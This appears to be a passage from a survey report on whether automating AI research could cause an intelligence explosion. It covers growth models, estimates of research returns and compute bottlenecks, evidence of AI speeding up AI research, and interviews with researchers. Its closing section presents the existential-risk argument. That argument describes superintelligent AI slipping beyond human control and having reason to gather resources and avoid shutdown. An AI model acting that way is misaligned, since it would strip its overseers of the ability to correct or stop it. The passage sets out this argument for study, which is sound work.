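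Robots also improve with practice. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on a robot model that learned from its own attempts and human corrections as well as from demonstrations. It folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra training roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour. These gains came from practicing each task, so they don't show that the model could do an unfamiliar one well.

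Results are much worse when the tasks are long and varied. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots in a realistic simulation on 50 household tasks that required moving around and using both arms. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks, even though the organizers supplied about 200 demonstrations of each task. A simulated kitchen is also easier than a real one in some ways, because nothing in it wears out.

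Robots have probably improved since then, and none of these tests directly compares the same system's physical and intellectual abilities. But the results fit Müller's view that physical skills lag behind intellectual ones. Moravec's observation therefore holds for general-purpose physical work, though no longer for every delicate task. It describes how hard these abilities were to build, not a law of nature, so AI researchers may yet close the gap.

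### What would slow an explosion

If Moravec is right, AI will be able to do most AI research before robots can do most manual work. An intelligence explosion would then start with improvements in software, while people went on building the factories and power stations, and robots would take over that work later. The claims about concepts and rules would also affect only the course of an explosion, because developers could answer them with robots, simulations or learning from examples. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out an explosion, but too many of its steps are doubtful.

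Heylighen's claim is the one that could slow an explosion. In the speed explosion described earlier, each doubling needs two years of design work, and computing speed becomes infinite in year 4. If each doubling also needed 12 months of physical testing, which faster thinking can't shorten, the first four doublings would take 36, 24, 18 and 15 months, and later ones would approach 12. After ten years the computers would be about 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed would still grow rapidly, but the growth would be roughly exponential and speed would not become infinite.

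If the testing took a week instead of a year, the doubling time would approach a week, which almost anyone would call an explosion. The pace therefore depends largely on how quickly the environment produces results. For a program that does AI research, the environment is mostly other computers, which produce results quickly except in the largest experiments. This is interaction in Heylighen's sense, but with an environment that gets faster as the technology improves. Results come more slowly in medicine, materials science, and any attempt to learn how a society will react to a new policy. An AI could therefore advance quickly in programming and mathematics for some time while its knowledge of living bodies grew only as fast as experiments allowed.

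## What kinds of growth self-improvement allows

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how much each improvement helps with the next, and on how long the next one takes. Economic models mostly describe the first factor, with improvements taking effect immediately. A strong enough feedback loop there leads to infinite capability in a finite time. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the time between improvements, which makes infinite capability much harder to reach, though growth can still be extremely fast.

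### The growth equation

Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability. The usual model makes the speed at which *A* rises proportional to *A* raised to some power *r* (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Doubling *A* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0, the speed never changes and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and *A* follows a hyperbola to a vertical asymptote. (A negative *r* means that progress slows down as capability rises.)

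Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to a system whose first doubling takes two years.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Type of growth | Years to grow 1,024-fold | Year of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | linear | 2,046 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | quadratic | 150 | none |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | slower than exponential | 28 | none |
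| 1 | 1 | exponential | 20 | none |
| 1.1 | 0.93 | hyperbolic | 15 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | hyperbolic | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | hyperbolic | 4.0 | 4 |

The last row is the hyperbolic curve from the start of the report. Bostrom's 18-month model also approaches an *r* of 2 once the machine does nearly all the design work.

Much of the dispute is about whether *r* is above or below 1, but for people living through the growth, the size of *r* over the next few doublings can matter more. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes 15 years with an *r* of 1.1 and 28 years with an *r* of 0.9, although only the first reaches infinity in finite time. With an *r* of 1.01, the asymptote is almost 290 years away.

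### Research that produces its own researchers

Economists estimate *r* by studying what drives research. A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too. For example, better computer chips power better tools for designing chips.

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for the growth of ideas in 1995. If *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology, then

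d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures the returns to having more researchers at once. It is usually at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as the fish do in Thorstad's pond.

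If the number of researchers is fixed and *β* is positive, the power of *A* is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones argued that past growth was exponential because better technology had allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

AI changes this because software can supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that *A* measures its efficiency, meaning how much research labor it supplies per unit of computing power. If *C* is the amount of computing power, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

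d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays fixed, this reduces to the growth equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, so growth explodes when *λ* is larger than *β*.

With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.4, for instance, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes progress 1.52 times as fast. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 1.32. The percentage growth rate still rises by 15%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *β* is 0.8 instead, the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the extra labor, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

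Jones's equation also gives a way to estimate whether *λ* is larger than *β*. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at *λ*/*β* times that rate. So if software has improved faster than research effort has grown, *λ* is probably larger than *β*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes this comparison, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster, though estimates of both growth rates are uncertain. In their model, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce much more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power.

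Even if *λ* is smaller than *β*, so that no explosion occurs, the feedback loop can speed up growth a great deal. If *λ* is 0.6, *β* is 0.8 and the human research workforce grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 7.5% a year in the long run. If AI does all the research instead, and computing power grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 30% a year, four times as fast.

### What extra researchers are worth

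These equations describe efficiency, not intelligence, so they treat any increase in AI labor as equivalent to more researchers of the same quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Its own model separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Progress can then feed back both by letting AI take on new tasks and by supplying more labor for the tasks it already does.

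Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the source of the speed explosion described earlier. He argued that one person with the expertise of two would achieve more than two experts working together, because people can share only what they put into words. The parts of a single large machine could share everything in detail, so he expected a machine *n* times as large to do much more than *n* times as much science, which amounts to a *λ* above 1.

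In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) criticizes the assumption that *λ* stays constant however large the workforce becomes. If *λ* stayed at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast and complete a year's progress in less than nine hours. A trillion times as many would need about half a minute. Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

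Trammell suggests that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or "parallelization technology", his term for the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard conclusion holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

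He still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Machines can share code and experimental records instantly, and new copies don't need years of training, so he thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. But hardly anyone has studied how quickly such tools improve. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

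Part of the difficulty is that some steps can't start until others finish. In a training run, for example, some calculations need the results of earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but they don't necessarily make any single run shorter.

### Why the waiting time matters

Ord explains that continuous equations usually work well for feedback because the steps are too short to matter. For example, a microphone close to its own loudspeaker howls because the sound keeps going round the loop and getting louder. If the two are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. But a step in AI development can last months or years, and an improvement can't help produce the next one until it is ready to use.

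Suppose each generation of AI takes a year and adds *A*² to capability, where *A* is the current level. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. The continuous version, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starts from the same level and reaches infinity after one year. Fixed-length steps can't produce infinite capability by any given date, however quickly the gains grow, because only finitely many steps happen by then and each adds a finite amount.

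Singular growth is possible only if the steps themselves get shorter. Ord proves that a loop of this kind produces it exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
- The gains, added up over all generations, exceed every finite limit.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on meet the time condition because they add up to two years. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also approach zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit. The gains don't need to get larger. If infinitely many generations fit into two years, adding one point per generation is enough for intelligence to grow without limit in that time.

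Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as two of Ord's examples show. Growth is not singular when the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, even though each generation multiplies capability by 2^*A*. If the generation times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01 for the *n*th generation, growth is singular even though each generation adds only 1/*n* to capability.

The same examples show that knowing whether growth is singular can be of little help in judging how dangerous it is. Suppose both systems start at a capability of 1 and their first generation takes a year. The non-singular system's capability reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years. The singular system takes about 100 years to reach its asymptote, and after 50 years its capability is only about 70. Ord himself writes that AI research could reach dangerous speeds without any change in the shape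 of its growth curve.

Ord's result matters more for what people should expect from a strong feedback loop. In the growth equation with a fixed *r*, all super-exponential growth has a vertical asymptote. Other continuous equations allow super-exponential growth without one, but only within a narrow range. In one, progress is proportional to *A* × log *A*, which could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. But if every step takes at least some minimum time, a strong loop normally produces super-exponential growth without an asymptote.

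Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related result with a delayed continuous equation. His model has a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the strength of the feedback that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. For fully automated research in Jones's equation, the number is *λ*/*β*.

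In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but leaves this number unchanged. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that AI is amplifying itself, and self-amplification may begin before progress visibly accelerates. The length of the development cycle also limits how fast growth can be. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however productive the researchers become. Shortening the cycle to one month raises the limit to about 130-fold a year.

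### Solomonoff's example with a minimum time

Solomonoff's original model assumed that the cost of computing initially halved every four years. Once machines matched the whole community of computer scientists, research would go twice as fast, so the cost would halve in two years. Spending on more machines would then enlarge the community further. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the human community, the equations reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending, this took about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half.

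Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. The assumption he doubted was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, most of it artificial, could grow a hundredfold in the 11-year case. He compared the effect to relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers arriving in a single year.

In the simplified version of his model, doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so capability reaches infinity at year 4. If no doubling can take less than 3 months, because engineers need that long to produce and install new chips, capability still reaches 16 times its starting level at year 3.75. After that, every doubling takes 3 months, so capability grows 16-fold a year. At year 4, when capability in the original model becomes infinite, it is 32 times its starting level in this one.

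This version has no singularity, but five years after the doublings stop getting shorter, capability is almost 17 million times its starting level. As in the earlier example of physical testing, how long the shortest possible step takes matters far more in practice than the fact that there is a minimum.

How long a self-improvement loop takes depends on what it improves. Ord estimates that developing a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades, and that improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent might redesign its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But he expects a loop that improves only the scaffold to run out of useful changes quickly, because the model stays the same, so continued improvement would still require the slower loops.

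### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it plausible that each trip round the loop would improve capability by a constant percentage while the generation time fell to some minimum. An intelligence explosion would then go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
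3. The generation time approaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If each generation doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year in the first phase to a month in the third, annual growth rises from twofold to 4,096-fold.

An intelligence explosion may end below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips and neural networks may each have limits well below what some other technology could achieve. Training data may leave out knowledge that people can't easily put into words. The explosion may also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the result would be omniscient or perfectly rational. Even an ideal reasoner would have to do experiments, and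 some chaotic systems might remain too hard to predict.

Burtsev shows how a ceiling could end self-amplification well before capability levels off. In his reference case, capability starts at 0 and the limit of the current approach is 1. The difficulty of further progress rises from 2 at the start to 4 halfway and 10 at a capability of 0.8. If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, his reproduction number falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. Self-amplification ends when this number drops below 1, at a capability of 0.6. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and restart it.

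People could find it hard to tell which phase they were in. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth equation with a fixed *r* would suggest an approaching asymptote. But if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year and would never become infinite. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, because the answer depends on everything that happens later. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

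### Several feedback loops at once

AI could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, which can design better chips and software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

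Growth becomes explosive, which in this paper means super-exponential, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. Suppose that each improvement in software or chips leads to another 0.8 times as large in the same sector and one 0.3 times as large in the other. Progress in either sector would fade on its own, since 0.8 is below 1. But equal improvements in both sectors lead to new ones 1.1 times as large in each, so progress builds on itself. Burtsev similarly finds that when laboratories learn from one another, the industry can be self-amplifying even if no single company is.

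In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with only 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Such limited automation in other sectors can matter this much if software research is close to the threshold.

The share of research that machines must take over for growth to explode depends on how well extra work on automated tasks can substitute for work on the tasks that people still do. If it can partly substitute, so that doubling the AI workforce multiplies total research effort by 2^*s*, where *s* is the automated share, the exponent in Jones's equation with one sector is 1 + *sλ* − *β*. Growth then explodes once *s* is larger than *β*/*λ*. With a *λ* of 0.6 and a *β* of 0.4, machines need to do just over two-thirds of the research. With a *β* of 0.8, even full automation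 isn't enough without help from another loop.

Bottlenecks make the requirement stricter. If extra work on automated tasks can't make up at all for less work on the rest, Amdahl's law applies, and any fixed share of human work eventually stops the acceleration. But Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, then 99% a hundredfold, then 99.9% a thousandfold, the whole job goes about 5, 50 and 500 times as fast, because the remaining human share shrinks as quickly as the machines speed up.

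This answers the claim that one bottleneck must halt an explosion, but only if automation keeps extending to the slowest tasks, such as building factories and running physical experiments. Ord's correction also applies to the six-year figure. If the real loops have a minimum generation time, real growth can't reach the simulated singularity, and six years is at most an estimate of how soon growth could become extremely fast.

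## What the evidence shows about AI speeding up AI research

Equations like these give the conditions for explosive growth but don't show whether real research meets them. Researchers have tried to estimate the missing numbers from the history of software, the spending of AI companies and, more recently, the work of AI agents. The estimates are rough, and several fall close to the line between progress that keeps speeding up and progress that fades.

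### Returns to software research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the ratio *λ*/*β* for several kinds of software. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, growth would explode when this ratio was above 1.

They call the ratio *r*, but other authors use that letter differently. In the previous section's growth equation, *r* was the power of *A*. When *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 but the power is 1.2, so the two values of *r* are not interchangeable.

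The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers measure how updates change its Elo rating. Extra computing time also raises the rating, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating gains into efficiency gains. About 99 Elo points count as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by how many tests of proposed changes the developers completed each day.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, well inside the explosive range. But this shortcut works only if growth is steady, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A statistical model that allows for jumps gave a ratio of 0.825, just below the threshold, but with a standard error of 0.15, the true value could be above it.

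At a ratio of 0.825, progress would slow only gradually. The ratio comes from a *λ* of 0.39 and a *β* of 0.48, and with those values, each doubling under fully automated research would take about 6% longer than the last.

The table gives the results for all five kinds of software.

| Field | Period | Statistical estimate of *λ*/*β* | 90% range | Growth rates divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | not given (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
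| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

The last four rows are much less reliable than the first. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. They used that one rate to narrow a very wide starting range of possible values. Logic solvers are the only field whose whole range lies above 1, but their rate of progress is partly a guess. Erdil and colleagues based it on another paper's remark that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and on their own assumption that hardware doubles every two years.

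Some rows also measure the wrong thing. The explosive model depends on how many AI researchers a given computer can run, but the computer vision figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which explains the same estimates for general readers, gives chess the most weight and concludes that the data are not strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion. It adds that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers try more complicated ideas. If so, software progress might slow without new chips.

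Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use these estimates to defend the strong singularity hypothesis. A draft of their paper mixed two columns of the table, giving the ratio of growth rates for linear programming (1.51) but the statistical estimate for reinforcement learning (1.58). It also printed the lower end of the computer vision range as 0.082 instead of 0.82. When a reader pointed this out, Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the ratios throughout, because he thought they depended less on the choice of model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the statistical estimates instead, because the ratios rely on the same model and add further errors. The choice hardly matters for the four fields with little data, since every central estimate is above 1 either way, but it determines whether the estimate for chess is above 1.

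The skeptics' evidence has a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed Bloom's data on productivity in the whole US economy and got a ratio of about 0.25, lower than Bloom's 0.32. But they also found hardly any sign in the data that research effort affects productivity. They think a similar criticism applies to Bloom's data on other industries, including the semiconductor figures that Thorstad relies on.

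### Whether researchers can replace computing power

All these ratios are based on the assumption that adding researchers is enough to speed up research. But AI researchers also need computers for experiments, and a software explosion would have to happen before anyone could build many more computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far extra labor can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

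They looked at how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024, while computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Suppose that wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If companies respond by using more than 1% more computing per employee, the two are substitutes, and a lab that is short of one can largely make do with the other. If they respond by less than 1%, the two are complements, and a shortage of either eventually holds back the work. Economists call this percentage response the elasticity of substitution, or *σ*. (In this paper, *r* is the price of computing.)

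If *σ* is above 1, the condition for a software explosion is still that *λ* is larger than *β*. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

They estimated *σ* in two ways and got opposite results:

- **Counting computing power directly, *σ* is about 2.6.** Companies bought far more computing per employee as it got cheaper, so the two look like strong substitutes.
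- **Counting experiments near the size of the latest models, *σ* is about −0.1.** The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two perfect complements.

The results differ because the models grew. A lab with ten times as much computing power can't run any more full-size experiments than before if its latest model takes ten times as much to train. Computing became cheaper, but full-size experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still put a growing share of their money into computing. In the first version, this means they were buying more of something that had become cheap, whereas in the second they were spending more on something that had become expensive, as people do when they can't manage without it.

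The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research computing was always a third as large as training computing. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

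The first estimate is also uncertain, because *σ* fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the critical threshold in their model.

How much AI can speed up research depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many. In the model, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't remove the bottleneck. AI's advantage over people in learning from small experiments would have to keep growing to loosen it.

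### How much AI helps researchers now

AI already improves AI to some extent. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, had found changes that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Although that gain is small, the use of AI in everyday research has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company once used chatbots to write snippets of code that they pasted into their files, and later used agents that could write and edit whole files.

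Most of the figures for 2026 come from the companies or their employees. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

- In a survey by METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of about four times.
- Anthropic also reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

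None of these figures measures how much research has sped up. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and eight times as much code doesn't contain eight times as many discoveries. Even if researchers did become four times as productive, total research effort would rise by less than that. If their work accounts for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, total effort rises by a factor of about 1.6 in a standard model, and by less if labor and computing are complements.

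According to a chart that OpenAI published and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents cost almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

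AI agents working alone have had less impressive results in tests. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimized program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000. The agents made only small contributions, while METR estimated that people would have gained about 4% for the same money.

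Developers' own tests show mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster, but solve few complex debugging problems. These speed gains may not last, because some programs that carry out a model's basic calculations already use about half of a chip's capacity and so can become at most about twice as fast on the same chip.

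Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think AI has so far found only the easy improvements. If so, counting the improvements AI made would exaggerate its contribution, because a robot that picks half the apples, all from the lowest branches, has done much less than half the work.

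Outsiders can check little of this. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried the simplest test he could think of by asking a commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single instruction and, when asked, tried various improvements with some apparent success. The new model was far weaker than the one that built it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), he concludes that AI already seems to speed up the process greatly while people still do some of the steps, but he thinks there is much less direct evidence that a system could build a significantly better successor on its own.

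### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and eight other economists roughly calculated how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no increase in human effort or computing power.

One analysis measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The analysis also estimates that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. In its model, this means that researchers need twice the effort to keep up the pace each time efficiency doubles. To keep up that pace, the 4.5-point gain must therefore double research productivity, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

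Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research productivity only about 1.5 times, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. They also think the gain per point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

The calculation is much more sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved than to the choice of index. If the index's points were half as large, each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, but each would be worth about half as much. The table applies the same method to four estimates of the rate of algorithmic improvement that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their other figures the same.

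| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (main stage of training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (main stage of training; the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 7% |

On the last estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But the required gain could also be higher. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns to research by dividing one growth rate by another, a shortcut that gave a result three times too high for chess. If their estimate is also three times too high, the required gain would be about 46%.

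The figure of 9% is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it instead by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number that compares the effect of improving those researchers with the effect of adding more. In older data, that number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a gain of 9% per point would require AI researchers to take up 30% of research spending already, and a gain of 15% would require about half. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. So either the older data no longer apply or engineers are overestimating how much AI helps.

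The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, which is slower but could make up for a shortfall in software research. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists write that the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. They see several ways an acceleration could fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

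### What AI researchers expect

People inside AI companies may know things that aren't in the published figures. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other businesses and nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

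Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about what would happen next, with researchers at the leading companies taking explosive growth more seriously than the more skeptical academics. Even so, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them, but almost all favored making companies disclose more.

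Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them for internal use, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on factors such as the company or the government. Those who expected internal use mostly pointed to the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power. Those who expected release pointed to the need for revenue. If companies do keep these models internal, evidence about the loop will become harder to get just as it becomes most important.

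These counts don't represent the opinions of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through papers and workshops on closely related subjects, recommendations from other participants, and contacts from an AI safety training program. Only 14% agreed to take part. The study also defined an intelligence explosion as *exponential* growth that eventually needs no human help, a weaker definition than many economists use. The gap between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unpublished results, but people who expect AI to advance quickly may also be more likely to work at those companies.

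### Results that should change people's minds

A skeptic should become less skeptical if algorithms improved faster and faster at a company whose human workforce and computing power stayed about the same. It would also be strong evidence if agents found large improvements in programs that people had already optimized heavily, and found them more cheaply than people could. Rapid progress alone should not persuade a skeptic, for the reason Burtsev gives.

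People who expect an intelligence explosion should become less confident if newer models keep writing more code but algorithmic progress continues at the same pace. They should also become less confident if AI still contributes only to tasks with little room for improvement, such as making existing programs use chips more fully.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power for experiments. If teams with ten times as much AI labor but the same computing power made little extra progress, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would look right, and an explosion in software alone would be unlikely. If those teams progressed several times as fast, skeptics would lose one of their best arguments. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computers,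 or both. Only the companies can run these tests on frontier research, and others could learn from the results only if the companies published them.

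## Whether superintelligence would be dangerous

Machines far more capable than people might simply do what people want. The standard argument for expecting danger is that nobody can count on this. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be beyond human control.
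2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon call step 1 the "singularity claim". Unlike the singularity hypothesis, it does not depend on how fast machine intelligence grows, so it could be true even if machines took a century to overtake people. Step 2 is the orthogonality thesis.

People who expect a loss of control usually argue that humans would struggle to overrule something that understands the situation much better than they do. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. If an AI system labels the defendant "high-risk", the judge may rarely overrule it, even though the system is fairly simple and the judge is experienced. It would presumably be much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argued for building an even more capable one. In the most extreme outcome Conitzer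 considers, the AI would think about the world in ways people could not follow at all, and asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Step 2 does not by itself establish the conclusion, because a machine that *could* have any goal might have a harmless one. Defenders of the argument usually add that most goals would give a very capable machine reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.

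### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island or calculating the digits of pi.

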